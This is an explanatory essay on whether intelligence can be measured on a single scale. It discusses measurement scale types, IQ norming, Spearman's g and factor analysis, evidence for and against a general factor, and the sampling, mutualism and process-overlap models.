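# Is intelligence a single quantity? The g factor, the Sentience Quotient and the scale from chimp to Einstein

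## What a single scale of intelligence would require

People often speak of intelligence as something a mind can have more or less of. A teacher calls one pupil brighter than another, a zoologist calls chimpanzees more intelligent than mice, and engineers describe an AI system as below, near or above human level. These comparisons seem to assume that every mind has a place on a single scale. If intelligence is a scalar, a quantity that one number can express, such a scale exists and any two minds can be compared on it. Otherwise, some questions about which mind is more intelligent have no answer, or the answer depends on which abilities are counted.

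Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale matters because schools, employers and clinics make decisions about people partly from a single score. It also matters for judging how close machines are to human ability. An AI system that has just overtaken the least able adults may be about to overtake the most able, or may still have far to go, and only a scale with meaningful distances could show which.

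Several measures are candidates for a single scale of intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman derived g, a general factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. Biologists compare species by brain measurements and batteries of tests. Robert Freitas's Sentience Quotient rates any matter that processes information by its processing speed and mass. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, drew a line from mouse and chimp to Einstein and beyond. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a formal measure for any agent. Research groups now compute capability indices, which combine an AI model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number.

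### Four separate claims

Someone who says that intelligence is one quantity may be making any of four claims. The weakest is that minds can be ranked, so that of any two minds, one is at least as intelligent as the other. A stronger claim is that the distances between minds on this ranking are meaningful. Saying that the step from a chimpanzee to a person is larger than the step from one person to another requires this stronger claim.

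A definite ranking doesn't imply that one underlying thing produces it. The decathlon ranks athletes by adding up points from ten events, but nobody infers from the ranking that a single bodily faculty does the running, throwing and vaulting. A ranking that holds among people also may not extend to animals and machines. A vocabulary test can rank adults who share a language, but it is useless for crows.

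Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is a reason to think people can be roughly ranked by intelligence. But this doesn't show how far apart they are, and it has no bearing on whether other species, such as octopuses, belong on the same scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for distances on a scale comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and had come no closer to agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) attributed the deadlock to the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it as any assignment of numerals to things by a rule, then sorted scales by how far one can change the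 numbers without defeating the scale's purpose.

| Scale | What carries meaning | Changes that do no damage | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences, and ratios to a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, periods of time |

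Below all of these Stevens put the nominal scale, on which numbers serve only as labels, like those on football players' shirts.

Whether it makes sense to compare gaps in intelligence depends on the scale. If three minds are at levels 1, 10 and 50, the lower gap is 9 and the upper gap is 40, so the upper gap looks more than four times as large. Replacing each level with its base-10 logarithm (the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number) keeps the minds in the same order but changes their levels to 0, 1 and about 1.7. The gaps are then 1 and about 0.7, so the lower gap is larger.

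If the original numbers lie on a ratio scale, both descriptions are true, because the upper pair differ by more units and the lower pair by a larger factor (ten rather than five). If the numbers record only an order, neither description is a fact about the minds, because both sets of numbers preserve that order equally well. Stevens therefore allowed logarithms only on ratio scales. He classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, but added that they are meant to approximate interval scales and can be used without defining zero intelligence.

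### How an IQ is made

The first intelligence quotients were quotients. A tester divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. Mental age was the age at which children typically pass the tasks the child had passed. Modern scores are still called IQs, but they are based on how a person ranks against others.

Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, reviews how scores were set for a widely used test. The publisher tested 2,200 people aged 16 to 90, a sample that closely matched the United States census in sex, ethnicity, education and region. For each of 13 age groups, it estimated the percentile for each raw score on each subtest, then converted the percentiles into subtest scores with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. (The standard deviation measures spread; on a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard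 deviation of the mean.) It then added up ten subtest scores for each person and fitted the sums to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The resulting IQs run from 40 to 160.

A person who does better than half of those of the same age therefore gets 100, whatever the raw score. Someone who does better than 84 in 100 gets 115, and someone who does better than 98 in 100 gets about 130. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, classes this kind of conversion as one that enforces a shape. It stretches and squeezes the gaps between raw scores until the scores fit the curve, whereas a linear conversion would keep the relative spacing. Suppose the best of 1,000 test-takers has a raw score of 60 and the runner-up 58. If the best score were 600 instead and the others stayed the same, no one's IQ would change under a purely rank-based conversion.

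In *The Bell Curve*, a chapter of *Measuring Intelligence*, Bartholomew (2004) says that David Wechsler, who designed the test, understood that any such measure has an arbitrary distribution and chose the bell curve for convenience. Bartholomew calls the curve a fiction, though perhaps a useful one, as a description of how g is spread through a population. The curve also has to substitute for data at the extremes, because only about one person in 30,000 scores above 160 on a bell curve, and a sample of 2,200 will most likely contain none.

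Psychologists disagree about whether IQ points are all the same size. On an interval scale, equal differences in score reflect equal differences in ability at every point of the range. Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, holds that IQ works this way, so that the difference between 80 and 90 equals the difference between 110 and 120. (He is chief scientist of a company that sells an online IQ test.) He says an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, because zero on the scale does not mark an absence of intelligence. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* instead puts IQ on an ordinal scale at best.

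IQ points are equal steps if intelligence within an age group is roughly bell-shaped, an assumption that the early testers stated openly. Edward Thorndike, in *Mental and Social Measurements*, showed how to turn ranks into amounts when the form of the distribution is known. Louis Thurstone's *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* assumed the bell shape. IQ scores are no evidence for it, because the conversion produces a bell curve however the ability is distributed. The ability could, for example, double with every 15 points of IQ, from 1 unit at IQ 100 to 2 at 115, 4 at 130 and 8 at 145. Everyone's rank, and so everyone's IQ, would be the same as now, but the step from 130 to 145 would be four times the step from 100 to 115.

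Evidence from outside the curve might help. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* refines a method that tests whether data satisfy certain ordering conditions that an interval scale implies. With this method, researchers can at least check for equal spacing, which is assumed in the usual conversion.

A more radical objection is that there may be no distances to find. Michell (2012) points out in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that Binet, the French psychologist who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, denied that it measured intelligence. Binet thought it produced "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which for practical purposes was as good as a measure. Michell explains the idea with an example from Kant. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal form a strict order, each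 included in the next. But humans differ from other primates in a different way than primates differ from other mammals, and neither difference is larger than the other. He argues that mental tests are similar. A harder arithmetic problem requires knowledge and strategies that an easier one does not, and the next problem up requires something different again.

This argument is weakest where it draws a conclusion about a person's ability from differences between the problems. If a single resource, such as some general efficiency of the brain, determined how far up the list each person got, the ability could still be a quantity even though the problems differ in kind. Michell replies that nobody knows whether any such general property exists. So the dispute over distances again raises the question of whether one thing produces the ranking.

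Most everyday uses of IQ withstand these objections because, as Michell grants, selecting or classifying people mostly requires only their order. Stevens thought averaging ordinal scores was strictly improper but often fruitful. Statisticians have attacked his typology itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to choose statistical methods ignore long-standing criticisms. But their objection is mainly about data analysis, and we still cannot tell from IQ alone how much more able one person is than another.

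### Why a ranking depends on weights

When there is more than one task, even the order of the agents can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose agent P scores 9 on the first task and 3 on the second, while agent Q scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, P leads by 6.0 to 5.5. If the second task counts double, Q leads by 5.67 to 5.0. P leads only if the first task carries more than three sevenths of the total weight, and the scores don't show whether it should. Marking one task out of 20 and the other out of 10 has the same effect as doubling the first one's weight, so a marking scheme can weight the tasks without anyone intending it.

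An agent R with scores of 9 and 6 would rank at least as high as P and Q under any weighting, because it does at least as well as both of them on each task. An agent that does worse than a rival on even one task falls behind when that task gets nearly all the weight. Without weights, the scores therefore give only a partial order, in which some pairs of agents have a definite order (R is above P) and others, like P and Q, have none. With many tasks, pairs with a definite order can become scarce. If results on ten tasks were unrelated, the chance that one of two agents beat the other on all ten would be 1 in 512.

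Pearson, the publisher of the Wechsler scale, faced this choice when it prepared the fifth edition, released in 2024. It based the full-scale IQ on seven subtests, down from ten in the fourth edition. Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* lists reasons including a closer relation to g, better prediction of outcomes such as school achievement, and smaller differences between ethnic groups. The company also thought that taking two subtests from each of the test's five areas would greatly underweight acquired knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems. These reasons are sensible, and they concern what the score is for. A publisher with other purposes could have picked other subtests, and some people would have ranked differently.

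### Correlation

How much the weights matter in practice depends on how closely results on different tasks are related, which is measured by the correlation coefficient, r. To compute r for two tests, we express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below that test's average, multiply each person's two numbers, and average the products. People who score above average on both tests or below average on both raise r, while people who score above average on one and below average on the other lower it. The coefficient is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when neither score helps a straight-line prediction of the other, and −1 when the scores lie exactly on a falling line.

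Canivez reports that, among 93 students aged 16 to 19, IQ on the fourth-edition Wechsler test correlated between 0.65 and 0.88 with broad measures of school achievement. At 0.65, students one standard deviation above average in IQ should average about two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean in achievement, with many individual exceptions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is 42 per cent at 0.65 and 4 per cent at 0.2. Neither correlation by itself shows that one thing causes the other.

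The subtests of the Wechsler scale all correlated positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. This eases the problem of weights, because when people who do well on one task tend to do well on the rest, pairs like P and Q become less common and different weightings give similar rankings. It doesn't solve the problem of distances, because doubling everyone's score on a test, or adding 50 points to it, leaves every correlation unchanged. Correlations also depend on the group tested, so tasks that correlate positively among American adults need not do so among species of monkey or among AI models.

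## Spearman's g: how one factor is drawn from many tests

Psychologists derive g from the correlations between tests, without observing it directly. Spearman introduced the method in a study of English schoolchildren. Psychology laboratories of the time measured simple sensory abilities, such as telling two musical notes apart, and Spearman wanted to know whether these were related to intelligence in ordinary life.

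### The study of 1904

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported on 123 people: 60 children from a village school in Berkshire, 37 boys from a preparatory school that mainly trained pupils for Harrow, and 26 adults. He measured the smallest difference in pitch, brightness or weight that a person could detect. For pitch, he plucked two notes on a one-stringed instrument and narrowed the gap between them until the child gave about eight right answers in ten.

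He measured intelligence in several ways. At the preparatory school he used examination rank, with and without an adjustment for age. At the village school he asked the teacher who was brightest, then who was brightest among the rest, and so on down the list. He also had the oldest girl rank her schoolmates for sharpness and common sense outside school, and got a second ranking from the next oldest child before the two could confer.

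For the 24 oldest village children, Spearman correlated tests of three senses with three rankings of intelligence. The nine correlations were all positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25. He then corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations smaller. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 on average, and the sensory tests at 0.25. He multiplied these two figures, took the square root (0.37), and divided 0.38 by it, which gave a corrected correlation of about 1. He concluded that the sensory tests had the same thing in common as the rankings of intelligence.

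Spearman's reasoning was new, so he tested it on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman, one a much better shot than the other, fired at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but his correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have, because both were aiming at the same bands.

Spearman had richer data from the preparatory school. He compared four school subjects, pitch discrimination and musical talent among the boys who took music lessons, and every correlation was positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. The correlations also followed a regular order. Classics tended to correlate most highly with everything else, followed by French, English, mathematics, pitch and music. Spearman explained this by supposing that all these activities drew, to different degrees, on "one fundamental function (or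 group of functions)", and that each also had a specific element of its own. He declined to say what the common function was, but put its share at 99 per cent for classics, 49 per cent for music and 19 per cent for judging weights.

These percentages are much less secure than they look. The pitch results from the preparatory school came from 22 boys, and Spearman had no repeated measurements of their hearing, so he had to guess the size of the errors for some corrections. Researchers at Columbia University had found a correlation of only 0.16 between students' perception of pitch and their grades. Spearman attributed this to rushed testing (22 tests in 45 minutes) and to university students differing less in ability than schoolchildren. Later psychologists kept his general factor but mostly looked for it in tests of reasoning, vocabulary and memory.

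### The one-factor model

We can write Spearman's idea as an equation for a person's score on any one test:

score = loading × g + specific part

The score and g are both measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The loading is the correlation between the test and g. The specific part covers whatever affects this test alone, including luck on the day. By assumption, it is uncorrelated with g and with the specific part of any other test.

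To find the correlation between two tests, we multiply out their equations and average over everyone tested. Every term containing a specific part averages zero. The remaining term is the first loading times the second loading times g squared, and g squared averages 1 because g is in standard deviations. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have these correlations:

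| Test (loading) | B (0.7) | C (0.6) | D (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| B (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| C (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

Four tests can form two pairs in three ways. If we multiply the correlations of the two pairs each time, we get the three tetrad products:

- A with B, and C with D: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- A with C, and B with D: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- A with D, and B with C: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

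The three products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. Spearman made this equality his test for a single factor. It is useful because it needs only the correlations and no prior knowledge of g. If C and D were both vocabulary tests and correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30, the first product would rise to 0.28 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and no single factor could account for all six correlations.

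Real data fit only approximately. In Spearman's table, the tetrad products for French, English, mathematics and music are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.36. With classics in place of music, they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

The loadings come from the correlations too. Multiplying A's correlations with B and C and dividing by the correlation between B and C gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of A's loading, 0.8. With dozens of tests there are far more correlations than loadings, and a computer searches for the loadings that reproduce all the correlations most closely. This procedure is a simple case of factor analysis.

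An estimate of a person's g is then a weighted sum of the test scores, with more weight on the tests that load highest. Plain addition works nearly as well. In the example, the sum of the four scores correlates at 0.87 with g, because the specific parts partly cancel out. With ten tests that each load 0.65, the correlation is 0.94. An IQ can therefore serve as an estimate of g, since it adds up scores on several subtests. Like an IQ, an estimate of g only places people relative to the group tested.

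### When one factor was not enough

Spearman had already come across an exception to his model. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, his calculation gave 0.86 instead of the value of about 1 it had given elsewhere. Each pair shared something that the other lacked. Spearman thought such overlaps arose only between very similar activities, but researchers with larger sets of tests found clusters of related tests throughout.

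Louis Thurstone centred his theory on the clusters. In the 1930s he gave 56 tests to 240 students and described the results with about seven primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation and memory. Many sets of factors can fit the same correlations, and Thurstone preferred the set in which each test loaded on as few factors as possible. His description did not include g at first. But the primary abilities correlated positively with one another, so analysts could repeat the factor analysis on the abilities and find a general factor one level up.

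Raymond Cattell divided general ability into two parts. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability is acquired knowledge and skills, such as vocabulary. His student John Horn developed the theory and rejected g altogether, calling it a hodgepodge of distinct abilities. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) reply that one of the theory's main predictions, a stronger genetic influence on fluid than on crystallized ability, has failed repeatedly, as Horn himself acknowledged. That result counts against the theory's account of how the two abilities develop, though the distinction remains in common use.

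In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. He arranged abilities on three levels, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as fluid and crystallized ability in the middle, and g at the top. In 2004, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* reported wide consensus on a hierarchy of this kind.

In a hierarchy, a test's loading on g is the product of the loadings that connect it to g. Suppose two vocabulary tests each load 0.9 on verbal ability, and verbal ability loads 0.8 on g. Each test then loads 0.72 on g. The two tests would correlate at 0.52 if they shared only g, but they correlate at 0.81 because they also share the part of verbal ability that is independent of g. The hierarchy can therefore include both Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's clusters.

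### Different tests, same g?

Carroll warned that the tests used to derive a general factor give it a "flavor". Horn went further and expected g to change from one set of tests to the next. If he were right, g would be a by-product of which tests were chosen, and people's rankings would shift with each new set.

In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested whether different test batteries yield the same g. They studied 436 adults aged 18 to 79, most of them twins raised apart or the twins' spouses and relatives. During a week of assessments, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries designed by different psychologists. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, another emphasised patterns and nonverbal reasoning, and the third was an early version of the Wechsler adult scale. No task appeared in more than one battery. From each battery separately,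 the researchers extracted several broad abilities and a g factor above them. The pairwise correlations between the three g factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

This is stronger evidence than the agreement between statistical methods, which earlier researchers had often cited. Johnson and colleagues point to a theorem showing that two weighted sums of the same tests will nearly coincide when the tests are numerous and positively correlated and all the weights are positive. The theorem does not cover sums of different tests. But the near-perfect figures describe the factors after the model has removed measurement error and everything specific to particular tests, so people's actual scores on the three batteries would agree less closely.

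*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the study with five batteries. The participants were 500 Dutch seamen of similar age, with a somewhat narrow range of ability. They took many tests of perception and dexterity but few of verbal skill. Nearly all the correlations between the batteries' g factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved a battery of four similar reasoning puzzles. So g hardly depends on the choice of tests when the set is broad, but a narrow set can give a noticeably different factor.

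There is agreement on how people rank, but not on which tests come closest to g. Many psychologists regard Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a sequence of abstract figures, as the purest measure. In the study of 436 adults, however, a slightly modified version of Raven's test loaded only 0.67 on g, while the three vocabulary tests loaded 0.81 or 0.82. A test of working out relationships from a family tree had the highest loading, 0.85. Yet when researchers compare broad abilities instead of single tests, fluid reasoning usually lies closest to g. *More than just 1 g* treats this reversal as a paradox that needs solving.

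### g outside the West

Most early evidence for g came from Europe and North America. Some cross-cultural psychologists suspected that g reflected Western schooling, or Western ideas of what counts as clever. For *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham searched for existing test data from non-Western, nonindustrialized countries and applied the same factor analysis to every data set. They used two modern methods to decide how many factors each set needed, rather than forcing the data to yield one.

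Warne reports the results in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), published by his employer, RIOT IQ. The search produced 97 usable samples, with 50,103 people in 31 countries of Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. The first round of analysis found a single general factor in 71 samples. The other 26 produced several factors, and in 23 of these a second round found a g above them. In total, g appeared in 94 of the 97 samples (96.9 per cent) and was about as strong as in Western samples. A separate study of 217 adults in Ecuador, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, found that all 55 correlations between 11 tests were positive.

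These results make it hard to argue that the positive manifold is peculiar to the West. They don't show that g is the same factor in every country, because different people took different tests, so one country's g couldn't be correlated with another's as the g factors were in the study of three batteries. Warne and Burningham caution that their data cannot be used to compare levels of ability between societies. The data also cover only what researchers chose to test, so they leave open whether people elsewhere value other abilities that such tests miss.

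### How much g covers

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. In the four-test example the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, an average of about 44 per cent. The 42 loadings in the study of three batteries ranged from 0.85 to 0.31, the lowest being for a task of tracing a path through a grid of dots. Their squares average 38 per cent. Johnson and colleagues suggest "perhaps half" as a general figure for mental ability. Their figure is higher partly because they base it on the broad abilities, where much of the error in single tests has averaged out.

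Measurement error accounts for only part of the remainder. The same researchers found that abilities such as memory span, numerical facility and the perception of shapes were related across batteries in ways that g did not explain. A model with only a g for each battery and no broad abilities fitted the data clearly worse.

In a typical test from the study, g accounts for 38 per cent of the variation in scores. If those scores are expressed on the IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation among people with exactly the same g would still be about 12 points. A person's g is therefore a useful guide to their average score over many tests, but only a rough guide to their score on any particular test.

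These shares, like the correlations they come from, apply only to the group tested. Abilities that everyone in the group has to the same degree contribute nothing to the shares.

### Weaker g among abler people

The share of variation in test scores that g accounts for may also depend on ability. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman proposed that tests correlate more strongly among less able people than among more able people. He called this the law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that g works like fuel. A shortage limits everything a person does, but when there is plenty, performance depends more on specific talents.

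*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and analysed their results on seven other tests. The main common component accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2 per cent among the high scorers. When the researchers divided the children by spatial or numerical ability instead, the gap was 5 to 7 percentage points.

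Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a span of a hundred years. On average, both the correlations between tests and the tests' loadings on g fell as ability rose. But *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* points out that only a little more than half of the individual studies confirmed the law, and judges the effect weak. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, are typical of the mixed results. They tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10 and found a stronger common component in the less able half at every age, but at 9 and 10 the difference was too small to rule out chance.

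Flaws in testing could produce the same pattern. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, object that supporting studies tended to compare people with IQs below 78 with everyone else, on tests that distinguished poorly between able people. When a test is too easy for able people, their scores bunch near the top mark and can't correlate strongly with anything. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test-takers, some of whom were ill, unmotivated or confused by the language. Such people do badly on every test at once, which raises the correlations among low scorers even if g works the same way at every level.

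Newer studies avoid dividing people into groups. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, a study of children, adds a g² term to the equation for each test. If a score equals 0.7 × g − 0.1 × g² plus a specific part, the score rises with g at a rate of 0.9 for someone one standard deviation below average, but only 0.5 for someone one standard deviation above. A negative number in front of g² is therefore evidence for the law. However, the result holds only if points on the test are equal steps, since stretching the upper end of the scale could straighten the curve.

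The question is still open. In 2025 Breit, Brunner and colleagues called the available evidence inconclusive when they introduced their new analysis of the Wechsler tests, *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*.

If the law holds, a single scale of intelligence describes people less well near the top. Among very able people, g would account for less of the differences between them, and more pairs would swap rank if the tests were weighted differently. We would therefore learn less about what two outstanding scientists can do from hearing that one is more intelligent than we would from the same comparison between two people of low ability. The Irish figures suggest that the effect is modest, since the common component still accounted for more than a third of the variation among the high scorers.

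## Whether g has one cause or many

Factor analysis finds a general factor in any set of tests whose correlations are all positive. Kovacs and Conway point out in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016) that this follows from algebra, whatever caused the correlations. So we can't tell from finding g whether people differ in one property of the brain that affects all their scores, or whether many separate causes combine to produce the same pattern.

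*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two possibilities with thermometers and economic indices. Readings from several cheap thermometers in many places correlate, and factor analysis yields one factor, temperature, which caused all the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures, but it doesn't cause any company's success. Psychologists disagree about whether g is more like temperature or an economic index.

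### The case for a single cause

Spearman came to think of g as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists looked for something they could measure. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, suggested that people differ in how fast they carry out mental operations, and Hans Eysenck suggested that they differ in how efficiently their nerve cells transmit signals. If either was right, a difference in one property would affect scores on every test.

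Genes that influenced such a property should also be related to scores on every test. Javier de la Fuente, Ian Deary and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits inferred from molecular data*. Using DNA from UK Biobank, a large British health study, they estimated to what extent the same genetic variants were related to scores on seven tests. One genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variation in the scores.

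People with larger brains also tend to score higher. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, cites a higher figure of about 0.4 for adults. On these figures, brain volume would account for 6 to 16 per cent of the variation in IQ. Kovacs and Conway cite a study in which the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in g.

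These findings make it hard to dismiss g as an accident of test design. But no known property of the brain accounts for most of g, and several properties with small effects could be separate causes. We would also expect the same genes to influence performance on different tests if each gene affected some small component that many tests use.

### Thomson's sampling model

The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw in 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In a 1916 paper, he used dice to show how the same correlations could arise without one. In the theory he built on this, the mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random share of them, and a person's score is the sum of the elements drawn. Two tests correlate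 because they share some elements.

Suppose there are 10,000 elements, all uncorrelated and equally variable, and each test score is the sum of the elements the test draws on. Test A draws at random on 64 per cent of them, B on 49, C on 36 and D on 25. A and B will on average share 64 per cent of 49 per cent of the elements, or 3,136. The correlation between two scores is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the number of elements in each test. For A and B, this is 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

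| Pair of tests | Elements in common | Square root of the product of totals | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3,136 | 5,600 | 0.56 |
| A and C | 2,304 | 4,800 | 0.48 |
| A and D | 1,600 | 4,000 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 1,764 | 4,200 | 0.42 |
| B and D | 1,225 | 3,500 | 0.35 |
| C and D | 900 | 3,000 | 0.30 |

These are exactly the correlations that Spearman's model gave for loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which are the square roots of the shares. The tetrad products are also equal, so the data would pass Spearman's test for a single factor even though no element was designed to enter every test.

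This model still has a general quantity, the sum of all 10,000 elements in a person's mind. Test A correlates with that sum at √0.64, or 0.8, which is its loading on g. But the sum doesn't act on anything. Two people can have the same total while sharing few strengths.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, simulated a version of the model with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of the abilities contributed to every test. One factor nevertheless accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in scores, and a standard statistical check showed no need for a second. Over a thousand repetitions, the average share was 29 per cent. Shalizi admits that one factor fits the simulated scores too well, because real test batteries need several. Purely random sampling does not reproduce the clusters of related tests that Thurstone found.

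*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three other difficulties that Jensen and Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, though they should draw on few elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage can destroy one specific ability, whereas the loss of shared elements should impair many. In a later paper, van der Maas and Kan doubt that the evidence behind these criticisms is robust.

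Tredoux objects that Thomson brought in a general ability without admitting it, because if any bond can contribute to any test, the pool of bonds is general intelligence cut into small pieces. He adds that solving a hard problem requires steps in the right order, which a random collection of elements has no way to organise. This second point is a serious objection to the model as a description of thinking, but it doesn't weaken the narrower argument that Spearman's correlations can arise from many independent causes.

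### Mutualism

In Thomson's model the elements have nothing to do with one another. Van der Maas and Dolan's group instead supposed that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a better memory can learn better strategies, for example, and the strategies make memory more efficient. They borrowed an equation that biologists use for species that benefit from each other's presence:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

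Here xᵢ is the level of one ability and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which it grows. The first term describes how the ability would grow without the others, at a speed set by aᵢ and up to a limit Kᵢ. The second term adds up the help from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of j's effect on i. The limits Kᵢ differ between people, but the strengths Mᵢⱼ are the same for everyone.

Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. The main simulation had 16 abilities with an average limit of 3, and every link had a strength of 0.05. The average final level was therefore 12, since 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12.

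The group drew the 16 limits independently for each of 1,000 simulated people, so someone with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. The final abilities still correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. This happens because each limit affects every ability. Raising one person's limit for one ability by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19. A gene that affected only the limit for memory would likewise become associated with all 16 abilities, which is how mutualism can account for shared genetic influence.

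The correlations stayed positive even when the researchers varied the strengths of the links and made about 5 per cent of the links negative. When they set strong links within four groups of abilities and weak links between the groups, the data produced four factors with a g above them, much as real test batteries do.

Scores from a single age can't distinguish mutualism from a single cause, because a one-factor model with equal loadings and a mutualism model with equal links give the same correlations. The psychologist Gilles Gignac therefore looked at development, and argued that the general factor is already stable from about age three, whereas mutualism should produce it gradually. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

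### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

Jensen wrote that "g is not a mental or cognitive process", meaning that it is not something a person uses while solving a problem. He explained that we could discover a process by observing one person, but would have to observe several to discover a factor. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a catastrophe could still reason but would have no g, because there would be nobody to differ from.

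Their example of colour vision shows that a process can be essential to every solution and have no part in any factor. Suppose a reasoning puzzle uses coloured shapes. Everyone needs colour vision to solve it, but among people with normal sight, colour vision explains none of the differences in score. It could explain many of the differences among people with partly impaired colour vision.

People who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well at rotating shapes in their heads, yet brain damage can impair either ability and spare the other. Such selective damage would be surprising if both tests relied on one general ability and nothing else. Defenders of g can reply that the damage affects only abilities narrower than g, or that g is a property, such as speed, of many separate mechanisms.

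### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway's own theory develops Thomson's idea of shared elements, but the sharing is not random. Tests of all kinds draw on executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind, update information and suppress distractions. Verbal tests also draw on verbal processes, and spatial tests on spatial ones. All tests therefore correlate, and tests of the same kind correlate most because they share these more specific processes too.

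The theory also includes a rule for how processes combine. Within one domain, such as the spatial, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another. Between domains it can't, because a person has to meet each demand separately:

chance of a correct answer = chance of meeting the executive demand × chance of meeting the spatial demand

Each chance equals eˢ/(1 + eˢ). To get s, we subtract the item's difficulty from the person's level on each process in the domain, multiply each difference by a number for how sharply the item separates people, and add up the results.

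Suppose solving a puzzle requires meeting both a spatial and an executive demand, and two people have chances of 0.6 and 0.9 of meeting the spatial one. If each has a 0.5 chance of meeting the executive demand, their chances of solving the puzzle are 0.30 and 0.45. If each has a 0.9 chance instead, they are 0.54 and 0.81, so the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.27. Weak executive processes therefore make differences in special talents less visible in performance, which would explain why g might be stronger among less able people.

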